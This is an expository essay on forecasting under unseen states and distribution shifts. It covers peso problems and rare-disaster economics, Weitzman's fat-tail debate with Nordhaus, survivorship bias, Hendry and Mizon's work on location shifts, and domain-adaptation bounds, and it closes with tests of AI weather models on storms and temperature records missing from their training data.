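Market prices can reflect states that have not occurred. Evans's *Peso Problems* defines the economic term "peso problem" as a situation in which a possible abrupt shift in the distribution of future shocks affects the rational expectations of people in the market. The name refers to the Mexican peso, which was fixed to the dollar from 1954 until the government devalued it in 1976. In the years before the devaluation, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits.

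Suppose investors correctly see a 5 percent chance each year that a currency will lose half its value. Even if they don't mind risk, they will hold deposits in it only if these pay about 2.6 percentage points more than dollar deposits. There is a 21 percent chance that thirty years pass without a devaluation. If that happened, an economist looking back would find that investors kept expecting a devaluation that never came and earned an extra 2.6 points a year for no apparent reason. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* presents a model of this kind, in which rational forecasts produce errors that seem predictable. As the Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains, such markets look flawed even if they are not. A trading model fitted to data from those thirty years would learn to hold the currency.

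The lender could look for similar evidence in the price of mortgage insurance, but that price combines the probability of an event with its size. A 10 percent chance of losing a quarter of the currency's value would produce the same 2.6 points. Investors who dislike risk also demand more than the expected loss, which makes the probability look higher than it is.

Rietz applied this idea to the whole economy in 1988. Shares have earned much more than safe assets, and ordinary swings in consumption seem too small to explain the difference. Rietz suggested that investors also feared a rare collapse like the Great Depression. In 2006, Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* extended the model, using disaster probabilities drawn from global history, especially the two world wars and the Depression. Barro found that the extended model could explain the high return on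 shares, the low return on safe assets and the volatility of share prices.

A rough calculation shows why rare disasters matter so much in these models. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) cites an estimate from 24 relatively developed countries that an economy has a 1.7 percent chance each year of entering a disaster, in which consumption falls by an average of 30 percent. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 4, an extra unit is worth 4.2 times as much after a 30 percent fall. If shares also lose 30 percent in a disaster, their expected loss from disasters is 0.5 percent a year, but investors weigh it as if it were 2.1 percent, so they require an extra return of about 1.6 percentage points. Ordinary fluctuations with a standard deviation of 2 percent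 justify only 0.16 points. With a 50 percent fall, the extra return for disasters would be nearly 13 points. The calculation treats the fall as sudden and permanent, which real disasters seldom are.

Barro pooled data from different countries, so a state that may be missing from one country's record still appears, though rarely, in the combined data. The lender could do the same with house prices abroad. Pooling assumes that other countries' hazards are a fair guide to those in the lender's own country.

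### How unknown parameters fatten the tails

Barro's disaster probabilities are estimates, but his investors treat them as known. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens when people are unsure of their model's parameters. In his main example, the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation that an analyst must estimate from limited observations. The true standard deviation could be larger than the estimate, which would make extreme falls far more likely. Averaging the normal distribution over the plausible standard deviations produces a Student-t distribution, which is almost the same as the normal in the middle but has fat tails.

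With thirty observations and a standard neutral prior, the Student-t distribution gives a fall of at least five estimated standard deviations a probability of about one in 86,000. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation gives one in 3.5 million. At ten standard deviations, the Student-t probability is about three trillion times the normal one, though both are tiny.

Weitzman combined these tails with the C^(−η) rule for the value of extra consumption. As the logarithm of consumption falls further, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of the size of the fall. Their product eventually grows without limit, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. With more observations, this growth starts at a larger fall, but no finite number of observations prevents it.

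To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption and linked it to the value a society places on its own survival. His "dismal theorem" states that the expected value of future consumption grows without limit as the value placed on survival does. In one of his examples, where η is 2 and survival is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, society would give up 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If survival is worth 100 times annual consumption, roughly in line with estimates for an individual life, society would give up 33 percent.

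The theorem assumes a stationary process. Weitzman wrote that learning about extremes from past data is much harder when the process itself is changing, as the climate is.

### Objections to Weitzman

Nordhaus objected to the assumption that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. That assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

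*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) shows the effect of such a limit by comparing a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of global warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. In its model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1 without warming. With η at 2 and no limit, the expected value of that unit is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If the value stops rising at 7°C, when seven eighths of consumption is gone, the paper's formulas give 11.8 for the thin tail and 10 for the fat one. The thin tail then justifies more spending because it gives moderate warming a higher probability, so a fat tail alone doesn't determine how much caution is worthwhile.

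But under the same formulas, the result depends heavily on the limit. If the limit applies only after consumption has fallen by 96 percent, the fat tail gives 25 and the thin tail 13. This supports Weitzman's reply in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), where he called infinity "a side show". He was concerned that the answer depends heavily on how the analyst limits the tail, and past data give little evidence of where the limit belongs. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), which answered an earlier version of the objections, he also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same utility function in his own climate models.

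Nordhaus objected that scientists rarely start from the near-ignorance that Weitzman's prior represents, and argued that a firm upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity. From ice-core records, he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman accepted that a prior with thin enough tails makes the result finite, but said that the result then depends on that prior. A limit on warming also doesn't limit how much damage that warming could do.

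Nordhaus also looked for sufficiently fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his simplified version of the theorem, the expected value is infinite only if η exceeds one plus the exponent of the tail. His estimates of the exponent were mostly around 4, so η would have to exceed about 5, which is higher than economists usually assume. For falls of more than 70 percent, the estimated exponent was 2.4, so η would need to exceed only about 3.4. These extreme falls matter most to the argument, but the evidence on them is thinnest and the estimate has a wide margin of error.

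Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities economists should consider when giving advice. Their exchange over limits fits this reading, since both accept that some limit exists but differ on whether an analyst may choose one and proceed with the usual analysis.

### Records kept by survivors

No record from the 188 countries includes a disaster that ended record-keeping everywhere. Smaller datasets have the same kind of gap if they come only from survivors.

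Suppose 100 lenders each face a 3 percent chance of ruin every year. After thirty years, about 40 remain. An analyst who studies only the survivors has 1,200 lender-years of data with no failures. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.25 percent on the annual risk of ruin, one twelfth of the true risk. Adding more survivors to the sample would lower the limit and make the error worse.

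Using (1 − h)³⁰ as the likelihood is a mistake if the analyst picked the lender because it survived. Its record would then contain no ruin whatever the hazard h was, so the thirty years provide no evidence about the hazard, and a uniform prior stays uniform. The chance of ruin in the next thirty years becomes 1 − 1/31, or 97 percent, instead of the 49 percent calculated earlier. The 49 percent figure is right only if the lender would have been in the data even if it had failed.

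Survivorship also distorts what a model learns about behaviour. Some lenders that took large risks were lucky and became very profitable, while the unlucky ones disappeared from the data. A model fitted to the survivors may overestimate how profitable large risks are.

The analyst can correct this by listing every lender that existed thirty years ago and following each one until it failed or the period ended. The list would show about 60 failures in 2,000 lender-years, which recovers the hazard of 3 percent. Nobody can make such a list for events that would destroy everyone who keeps records, so estimates of those hazards need other evidence. For asteroid impacts, Weitzman points to astronomers' knowledge of orbits, which does not depend on how many impacts people have survived.

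## What theory says about forecasts after the distribution shifts

A forecaster can know the true distribution of house prices and still forecast badly if that distribution changes before the outcome is known. Econometricians have worked out which standard results about forecasting fail in that case. Machine-learning theorists have studied how much worse a classifier can perform on data from a different distribution than the one it was trained on.

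### The best predictor while the distribution holds

The conditional expectation of an outcome is its average value given what the forecaster knows. Forecasters often judge accuracy by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the outcome has conditional mean m and variance σ², a forecast f has an MSE of

σ² + (m − f)²

This is smallest when f equals m, so no forecast beats the conditional expectation. Its errors also average zero, which makes it unbiased.

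This argument assumes that the mean the forecaster calculates is also the mean of the outcome. Hendry and Mizon (2010), in *On the Mathematical Basis of Inter-temporal Optimization*, drop that assumption by attaching a date to every expectation. If the mean moves by Δ after the forecast, the old conditional expectation has an average error of Δ and an MSE of σ² + Δ². Adding a correction δ to the old forecast lowers the MSE whenever δ has the same sign as Δ and is less than twice its size. But choosing the best correction in advance would require knowing the future distribution, and Hendry (2017) remarks in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* that a forecaster would need a "crystal ball" for that. Hendry compares the situation to geometry on a globe, where the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees because Euclid's theorem, though correct,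 applies to flat surfaces.

Missing information also harms forecasts more after the distribution shifts. In a stationary world, a lender that ignores interest rates forecasts defaults less accurately, but its errors cancel out over the years because rates vary around their usual level. If rates move to a new level and stay there, the errors tend to have the same sign.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

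Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish three reasons why an outcome may be unpredictable.

An outcome is intrinsically unpredictable when nothing the forecaster knows changes its distribution. Past spins of a fair roulette wheel don't help a player predict the next one, but the player still knows the odds.

Instance unpredictability comes from a known distribution with fat tails. The forecaster can calculate how often extreme outcomes occur, but not when the next one will come or how large it will be. A disaster with the same small probability every year is an example.

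Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution itself shifts at a time and in a way that nobody anticipated. Probabilities calculated beforehand are then wrong.

A run of extreme values, as in Hendry and Pretis's example of a falling mean, suggests a shift in the distribution rather than a fat tail. In any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most one in 100, so the probability of two independent ones in a row is at most one in 10,000. Hendry and Mizon point to runs of bad years in Barro's count of 84 falls in consumption of more than 10 percent, in 21 countries over about 150 years. The falls lasted about three and a half years on average.

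The same event can be an extreme value in one variable and a location shift in another. If house prices fall by 20 percent in one year and then resume their usual growth, the growth rate has a single extreme value, but the price level has a location shift because prices stay below their old path. Whether there is a break also depends on the model. Clements and Hendry (2010) point out in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that a model with a variable that switches on at the date of the change can have constant parameters throughout. The forecaster usually learns that date only after the change.

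Giving the shifts themselves a probability distribution could remove extrinsic unpredictability, and the conditional expectation under that wider distribution would again be the best predictor. Hendry and Mizon think it "highly unlikely" that anyone can write down such a distribution once and for all, because innovation keeps producing new kinds of change. They offer this as a judgement about economies, without proof. They accept that forecasters may foresee some shifts using surveys, leading indicators or prediction markets. But knowing the cause of a shift may not help much. Oil prices, for example, help explain inflation but are at least as hard to forecast.

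### Expectations about later expectations

If the lender forecasts a default rate of 3 percent two years from now but expects to raise that forecast next year, it should raise the forecast today. Under the law of iterated expectations, today's expectation of tomorrow's forecast equals today's forecast, so revisions average zero. Economists use the law to reduce a long chain of future expectations to one present calculation.

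Hendry and Mizon prove in both papers that the law of iterated expectations can fail when the distribution shifts between today and tomorrow. The usual proof multiplies the distribution of tomorrow's value, given today's, by the distribution of today's value to get their joint distribution. After a shift, the first factor comes from the new regime and the second from the old one, so their product need not be the joint distribution in either regime.

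A simple series shows the effect. Each value equals a constant c, plus half the previous value, plus noise that averages zero:

yₜ = c + 0.5yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Suppose the expected next value is c + 0.5y, where y is the current value. The long-run mean is then 2c, so it rises from 2 to 6 when c changes from 1 to 3. The average forecast is 2 if the rule and the distribution of y both come from the old regime, and 6 if both come from the new one. If the forecaster learns the new rule, 3 + 0.5y, while y still follows its old distribution, the average forecast is 4. The forecast therefore rises by 2 on average, although the law of iterated expectations implies an average revision of zero.

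Hendry and Mizon acknowledge that the law of iterated expectations still holds within any single distribution, but their result limits its use for expectations that people form at different dates. Their main target is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which is common in central banks and has households and firms plan ahead using conditional expectations. They conclude that the mathematics behind such models is invalid when unanticipated location shifts occur. An economist could restore the law by assuming that people already allow for every possible shift, but this requires a distribution that covers all of them.

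### Why shifts in the mean do the most damage

Clements and Hendry list seven sources of forecast error. Two are changes after the forecast, one in average levels and one in how variables respond to one another. Two more are mistakes in how the model describes those features of past data. The other three are errors in the latest measurements, errors in the estimated parameters, and unavoidable noise.

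Clements and Hendry call unanticipated location shifts the "key culprit" in forecast failure because they push errors in one direction, so the errors don't average out. Failing to account for a past location shift has a similar effect, but tests on the existing data can often find that mistake. Noise and estimation error mostly make forecasts less precise.

Other parameters can change greatly with little visible effect. Hendry and Mizon simulated two related series and changed every coefficient by 30 to 40 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the intercepts by more than 100 times. A plot of the data showed no obvious break. Changes in slopes and intercepts can offset one another, leaving the average level unchanged.

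A location shift also keeps causing errors, because most forecasting models pull their forecasts towards a long-run mean estimated from past data. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, count almost all regression equations among these models. If the mean changes near the end of the data, the forecasts keep moving back towards the old one.

### A worked example

Suppose the noise in the series above has a variance of 1, and a forecaster has learned the old rule exactly, forecasting each value as 1 plus 0.5 times the previous value. Then c rises from 1 to 3, which raises the long-run mean from 2 to 6.

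Each new value is now 3 + 0.5 times the previous one, plus noise, so the forecast is too low by 2 on average. This average error doesn't shrink as new data arrive. On average, the series climbs through 4, 5 and 5.5 towards 6, while the forecasts climb through 2, 3 and 3.5 towards 4. The shift raises the MSE from 1 to 2² + 1 = 5 in every period.

Differencing removes this bias. Subtracting the equation for one period from the equation for the next eliminates c, whatever its value:

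yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = 0.5(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) + εₜ₊₁ − εₜ

The forecaster leaves out the noise terms and predicts yₜ + 0.5(yₜ − yₜ₋₁). The error is εₜ₊₁ − εₜ, which has mean zero and variance 2 because it contains two independent noise terms. The MSE is therefore 2, compared with 5 for the old model after the shift and 1 for the old model without a shift.

Intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. After the shift, the latest error is 2 + εₜ, so adding it cancels the bias and brings in one extra noise term. In this example, the corrected forecast is exactly the same as the differenced one. Averaging several recent errors reduces the extra noise but makes the correction slower. A still simpler method is to repeat the last value. The MSE of each method is as follows:

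| Forecast | No shift | 1st value after shift | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Differenced, or last error added | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of last four errors added | 1.25 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Last value repeated | 1.33 | 5.33 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.35 |

None of the three methods helps with the first value after the shift, because the forecaster has to predict it from data that contain no trace of the change, and all three do slightly worse than the old model there. They do better afterwards because, as Clements and Hendry explain, the latest data already include the effects of the shift, even if the forecaster doesn't know what caused it.

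Repeating the last value gives the lowest total error over the five periods, although it ignores the structure of the series. This fits Petropoulos and colleagues' remark that such naive forecasts are often hard to beat. They also report that smoothed versions of differencing can beat the naive forecasts while keeping the economic content of the original model.

Whether differencing is worthwhile depends on the size and frequency of shifts. In this example, it adds 1 to the MSE in every period, while the old model's bias adds the square of half the shift. Once the shift is in the data, differencing is better only if the mean has moved by more than 2. If a shift of 4 comes every twenty periods, differencing is worthwhile only if the forecaster would otherwise take more than six periods to correct the old model. Differencing also makes forecasts more sensitive to measurement errors. If the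 latest value is too high by 1, the differenced forecast is too high by 1.5 and the old model's forecast by 0.5. Differencing can still be worthwhile on real data. In a test by Hendry and Mizon on Japanese exports around the 2008 crisis, it lowered the root mean squared error from 0.124 to 0.098.

Forecasters can combine methods. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) weights corrected and uncorrected forecasts by their realized losses, so a harmful correction loses weight. Corrections can also come from similar past episodes. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) adjusts forecasts of the 2021 inflation using errors from an episode in 1978–79, and the software described in *postshock* (2026) estimates the effect of a shock from other series that went through similar ones. These last two methods can provide a correction before the forecaster's own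 series has produced any errors, but someone still has to suspect a shift and judge which past cases resemble it.

### When policy causes the shift

Some shifts happen because people respond to a change in policy. Suppose the lender has always repossessed a house after three missed payments, so few borrowers who could afford to pay stopped paying. If the government bans repossessions for a year, some borrowers who can afford to pay may stop. The old link between income and default then no longer holds, even though the borrowers' incomes are the same.

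The economist Robert Lucas argued that a change in policy also changes the relationships an economic model has estimated from people's behaviour, because people choose their behaviour partly in response to policy. The usual example is the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which inflation was higher when unemployment was lower. If a government tries to use this relationship by accepting higher inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment fades.

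In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) thought this problem had "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting but was fundamental for comparing policies. The worked example suggests that the tasks differ because a differenced forecast can recover from a policy change within a few periods, but the government can't use it to predict the policy's effects beforehand.

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models of people's decisions, such as DSGE models. Hendry and Mizon argue that these models fail Lucas's own test because their derivations assume that the distributions behind people's expectations never change.

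### How much worse can a classifier get?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one distribution, the source, and then work on another, the target. Their example is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then applied to a new user's. For a classifier h from a chosen class of classifiers, they proved that

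target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways this class of classifiers can detect. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often a pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. Researchers can estimate d without target labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. With finite samples, the bound also includes a term for sampling error.

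If the lender's model has a source error of 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10, and λ is 0.04, the target error is at most 0.19, or 19 percent.

The bound can become useless when the supports do not overlap. Suppose annual price changes lie between 1 and 7 percent in the lender's records, and between −15 and −5 percent in the new regime. One classifier predicts default when the change is below −3 percent, and another when it is below −20 percent. They agree on every old case but disagree on every new one, so half the divergence is 1. The bound is then at least 100 percent, which any classifier satisfies. If none of the old borrowers defaulted, both classifiers fit the records perfectly, and the records provide no basis for choosing between them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes more generally that when the source data lack support for the target,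 more data may not lead to a correct estimate of the target error without further assumptions.

The bound can also fail to help when the inputs are unchanged. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the divergence is zero, but every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1. λ is therefore 1, and detecting this requires new labels.

A classifier may still extrapolate well when the bound on its error is high, but the bound does not guarantee that it will.

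### Recognising a crisis and predicting one

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, applies this theory to a process that switches between calm and crisis. If a share π of the training data comes from crises and the next period has a probability p of being one, then

future error − training-mix error = (p − π) × (crisis error − calm error)

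For example, a model might be wrong 10 percent of the time in calm periods and 40 percent of the time in crises. If crises make up 5 percent of the training data and the chance of a crisis next period is 20 percent, the expected error rate rises from 11.5 to 16 percent.

When the training data contain no crises, adding more calm data cannot remove the risk of error in a crisis. The proof compares two worlds with identical calm periods but opposite correct answers for a kind of input that appears only in crises. Both worlds produce the same training data, so no method can tell them apart, and in at least one of them the method will be wrong on such inputs at least half the time. Poudel states the minimum excess error as the crisis probability times half the divergence, but under the paper's own definition of divergence, the proof supports only half that amount.

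Poudel, an independent researcher, tested the theory on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. In each of 84 windows, Poudel trained five types of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. A statistical model used returns and recent volatility to label each day calm or crisis. Half the estimated divergence between the two regimes averaged 0.93, which means a classifier could correctly label about 96 percent of days if the regimes were weighted equally.

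Recognising a crisis did not help predict how many crisis days the test period would contain. The predicted loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the measured loss when it was calculated using the actual share of crisis days in the test period, but 0.084 (95 percent interval −0.097 to 0.272) when it was calculated using only training data.

The study's design partly explains this contrast. Volatility helped define the crises and was also an input for recognising them, so high accuracy was likely. The calculation with hindsight used the change in the share of crisis days on both sides of the comparison, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. The version that used only training data relied on the chance that a crisis day follows a calm day, which is different from the share of crisis days over two years. A better forecast of that share might have done somewhat better.

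A record may also contain too few crises to estimate precisely how often they occur. Suppose an eight-year record contains three separate crises, and that crises begin independently at a constant rate. A 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about one every thirteen years to slightly more than one a year. Recording prices every minute instead of every day would not narrow the interval, because the record would still contain only three crises.

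## Weather models tested on storms and records absent from training

Weather researchers can test how a model handles events absent from its training data more directly than mortgage lenders can. They can remove every violent storm from the training data, retrain the model, and compare its forecasts of real storms with those of a model trained on all the data. They can also score a model's forecasts for days when the weather later breaks records.

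The models in these tests are neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. A typical network predicts the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input, repeating the process to forecast ten days or more ahead. Traditional forecasts come from equations of atmospheric motion, which apply to record-breaking weather as well as to weather within the historical range. The usual benchmark is the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that AI models now match or beat physics-based models on most average scores. But averages include few extremes, and even fewer that exceed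 anything in the training data.

### Deleting the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the deletion experiment on FourCastNet, an AI weather model that is fairly cheap to train. They measured a storm's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, and made five training sets from the weather of 1979–2015:

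- all the data;
- the data without any global snapshot in which tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed a quarter of the snapshots and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5;
- a set of the same size and seasonal mix, with snapshots removed at random but every strong storm kept;
- the data without strong storms in the tropical Western Pacific;
- the data without strong storms in the tropical North Atlantic.

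They trained five models on each set from different random starting weights, 25 models in all. They then tested every model on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours, which is roughly Category 5. For each storm, they ran each model from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

In 2023, the winds of Hurricane Lee, one of the 20, increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all forecasts from the models trained with strong storms showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without them showed Lee weakening and then slowly recovering, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

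The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day. After that, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, it was already stronger than any in training, and the models predicted that it would weaken. This resembles the economic forecasts that keep returning to an old average after a location shift. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable.

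The forecasts showed a plausible Category 3 storm where a Category 5 storm was coming, and nothing in the output indicated the error. On ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms, these models scored about as well as the models trained on all the data, so they would have passed a test on held-out ordinary weather.

### What the failure depends on

The models trained with data removed at random forecast the 20 storms about as well as those trained on all the data, so the smaller training set does not explain the failure. A lack of low-pressure examples does not explain it either, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa and the training data still contained plenty of them.

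Sun and colleagues think the higher-latitude storms did not help because they work differently from tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released by condensing water, and their winds rise steeply as pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes draw on temperature contrasts, and very low pressure can occur there with light winds. The training data thus contained pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone, but not its combination of pressure, wind and heat.

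Training on strong storms in one ocean did help models forecast them in another. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that every Western Pacific storm in the test would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as the models trained on all the data for three of the 13 storms, but worse on the rest, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. About half of the snapshots deleted in the global experiment came from Western Pacific storms.

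The team also checked whether the models had failed to learn a physical law. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient nearly balances the forces from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. All the models broke this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, including those that forecast the storms well. Enforcing the balance might therefore do little to improve forecasts of unseen storms.

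A removal experiment can isolate the effect of leaving events out of training because its models differ only in their training data, and the random removals control for the amount of data. When a model misses a real record, nobody knows what it would have predicted if it had trained on similar events. It might have missed the record because the event was new, because such events are hard to predict anyway, or because of how researchers chose and measured them.

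Testing on real events also lets researchers evaluate the newest models, which cost far more to retrain than FourCastNet, and captures changes that no experimenter thought to remove from the training data. Removing storms also creates an artificial gap, because the training data stopped at 988 hPa and the test storms were below 970 hPa, whereas a real record may break the old one only narrowly. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but the experiment covers only one model and one kind of storm.

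### A quarter of a million local records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested newer models on real records. For each grid cell of land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted 2020 values beyond these limits as records, which gave 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. The number of separate events is much smaller, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

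The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and all three beat it on wind. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and smaller beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

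The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and they predicted too few records overall. Zhang and colleagues compared this behavior to a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records. The team concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

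### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme rewards forecasters who predict extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. It matters here because each of the three AI models gives a single forecast that approximates the average of the possible outcomes, which minimises squared error.

Suppose a day's temperature differs from normal by a predictable part with a standard deviation of 4°C and an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 2°C, both normally distributed and independent. The ideal average forecast equals the predictable part, and over all days its errors average zero. On days that turn out 10°C above normal, however, the unpredictable part has contributed, on average,

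10 × 2² / (4² + 2²) = 2°C

Even an ideal forecast is on average 2°C too low on days 10°C above normal and 3°C too low on days 15°C above normal, so its bias grows linearly with the day's departure from normal. Adding 2°C to every forecast would cut the mean squared error on the 10°C days from 7.2 to 3.2, but double it over all days, from 4 to 8.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute Zhang's conclusion in *Beyond the record*. They argue that any forecast of the average should be expected to underpredict records by more as the record margin grows, so this pattern is poor evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

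The objection doesn't explain why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that HRES has an advantage on records because it is a single simulation of the weather, which is not pulled towards the average. That would not be enough in the example above, because a single run with its own independent 2°C of random variation would also be 2°C too low on average on the 10°C days, and its mean squared error would be higher, at 11.2. HRES must have been more accurate in some way, or inclined to predict extremes, or helped by the data used to judge it.

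Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and made several checks. The errors they reported over all days gave no sign that any model consistently exaggerated extremes. They also compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that a model predicted. For this comparison they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts, which lets a cautious model predict more records. HRES still had the better combinations of precision and recall.

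The most useful check selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had the smaller error. An ideal forecast of the average would have had a smaller error than a single run in these cases, so selection by outcome cannot explain this result. However, the check covers far fewer cases and leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

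Developers fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. This weakens the claim about extrapolation, because if a model does badly on records that were in its fine-tuning data, their absence from training can't be the whole reason.

Results also depend on the reference data. When Zhang and colleagues identified the records of 2020 from ECMWF's own analysis instead of ERA5, the number of wind records rose from 53,345 to 338,235, while heat records rose by only about 5 percent. They found HRES ahead under both references. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that model rankings can reverse when only the reference changes.

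### Ensembles and the probability of a record

Forecasters need an ensemble, rather than a single forecast, to estimate the probability of an unobserved state. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that represent different ways the weather could develop. If five of 50 members break a record, the forecast probability of a record is 10 percent. Newer AI models produce ensembles, and two studies from October 2026 compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

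Both scored every day, whether or not it set a record, so false alarms counted as well as misses. One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Wessel and colleagues tested heat forecasts over land in 2022, with records measured against 1979–2017. Three days ahead, the Brier score for record heat was 24 percent better for WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model, than for the physics-based ensemble. Of the records that occurred, 39 to 45 percent were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time. The figure for WeatherNext 2 was 9 to 17 percent. Using the share of members as the probability would have given all those records a probability of zero and therefore an infinite log loss, whereas the Brier score for such a miss is at most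 1.

A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's complete misses to between 9 and 16 percent, so most of them could be corrected without a new model. WeatherNext 2 still had the better Brier score.

Some of these records may fall within the range of WeatherNext 2's training data, which ran through 2021 for the 2022 forecasts. A day that broke the 1979–2017 record could still be cooler than a day in 2018–2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the records of 2022 with 1979–2021, which covers the training years of all four AI ensembles they tested. They also raised the thresholds step by step beyond the old record.

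Judged against ERA5, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold at almost every lead time and threshold. Their advantage on heat grew at thresholds further beyond the record, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted very large records too often. Their advantage on wind shrank at higher thresholds and longer lead times. Some of the gains came mainly from days without a record, so a better score doesn't always mean better warning of records.

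Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still outperform AI models on record-breaking events, but note that almost all the tests supporting this used AI models that produce a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error. The results for heat suggest that the conclusion does not apply to AI ensembles, at least for local records. For wind, this is less clear.

A local record is also only modestly new to a global model, because a temperature never recorded in one Siberian grid cell may be common in Spain. These studies test values outside the local training range, but most of those values probably lie well within the global range.

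### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

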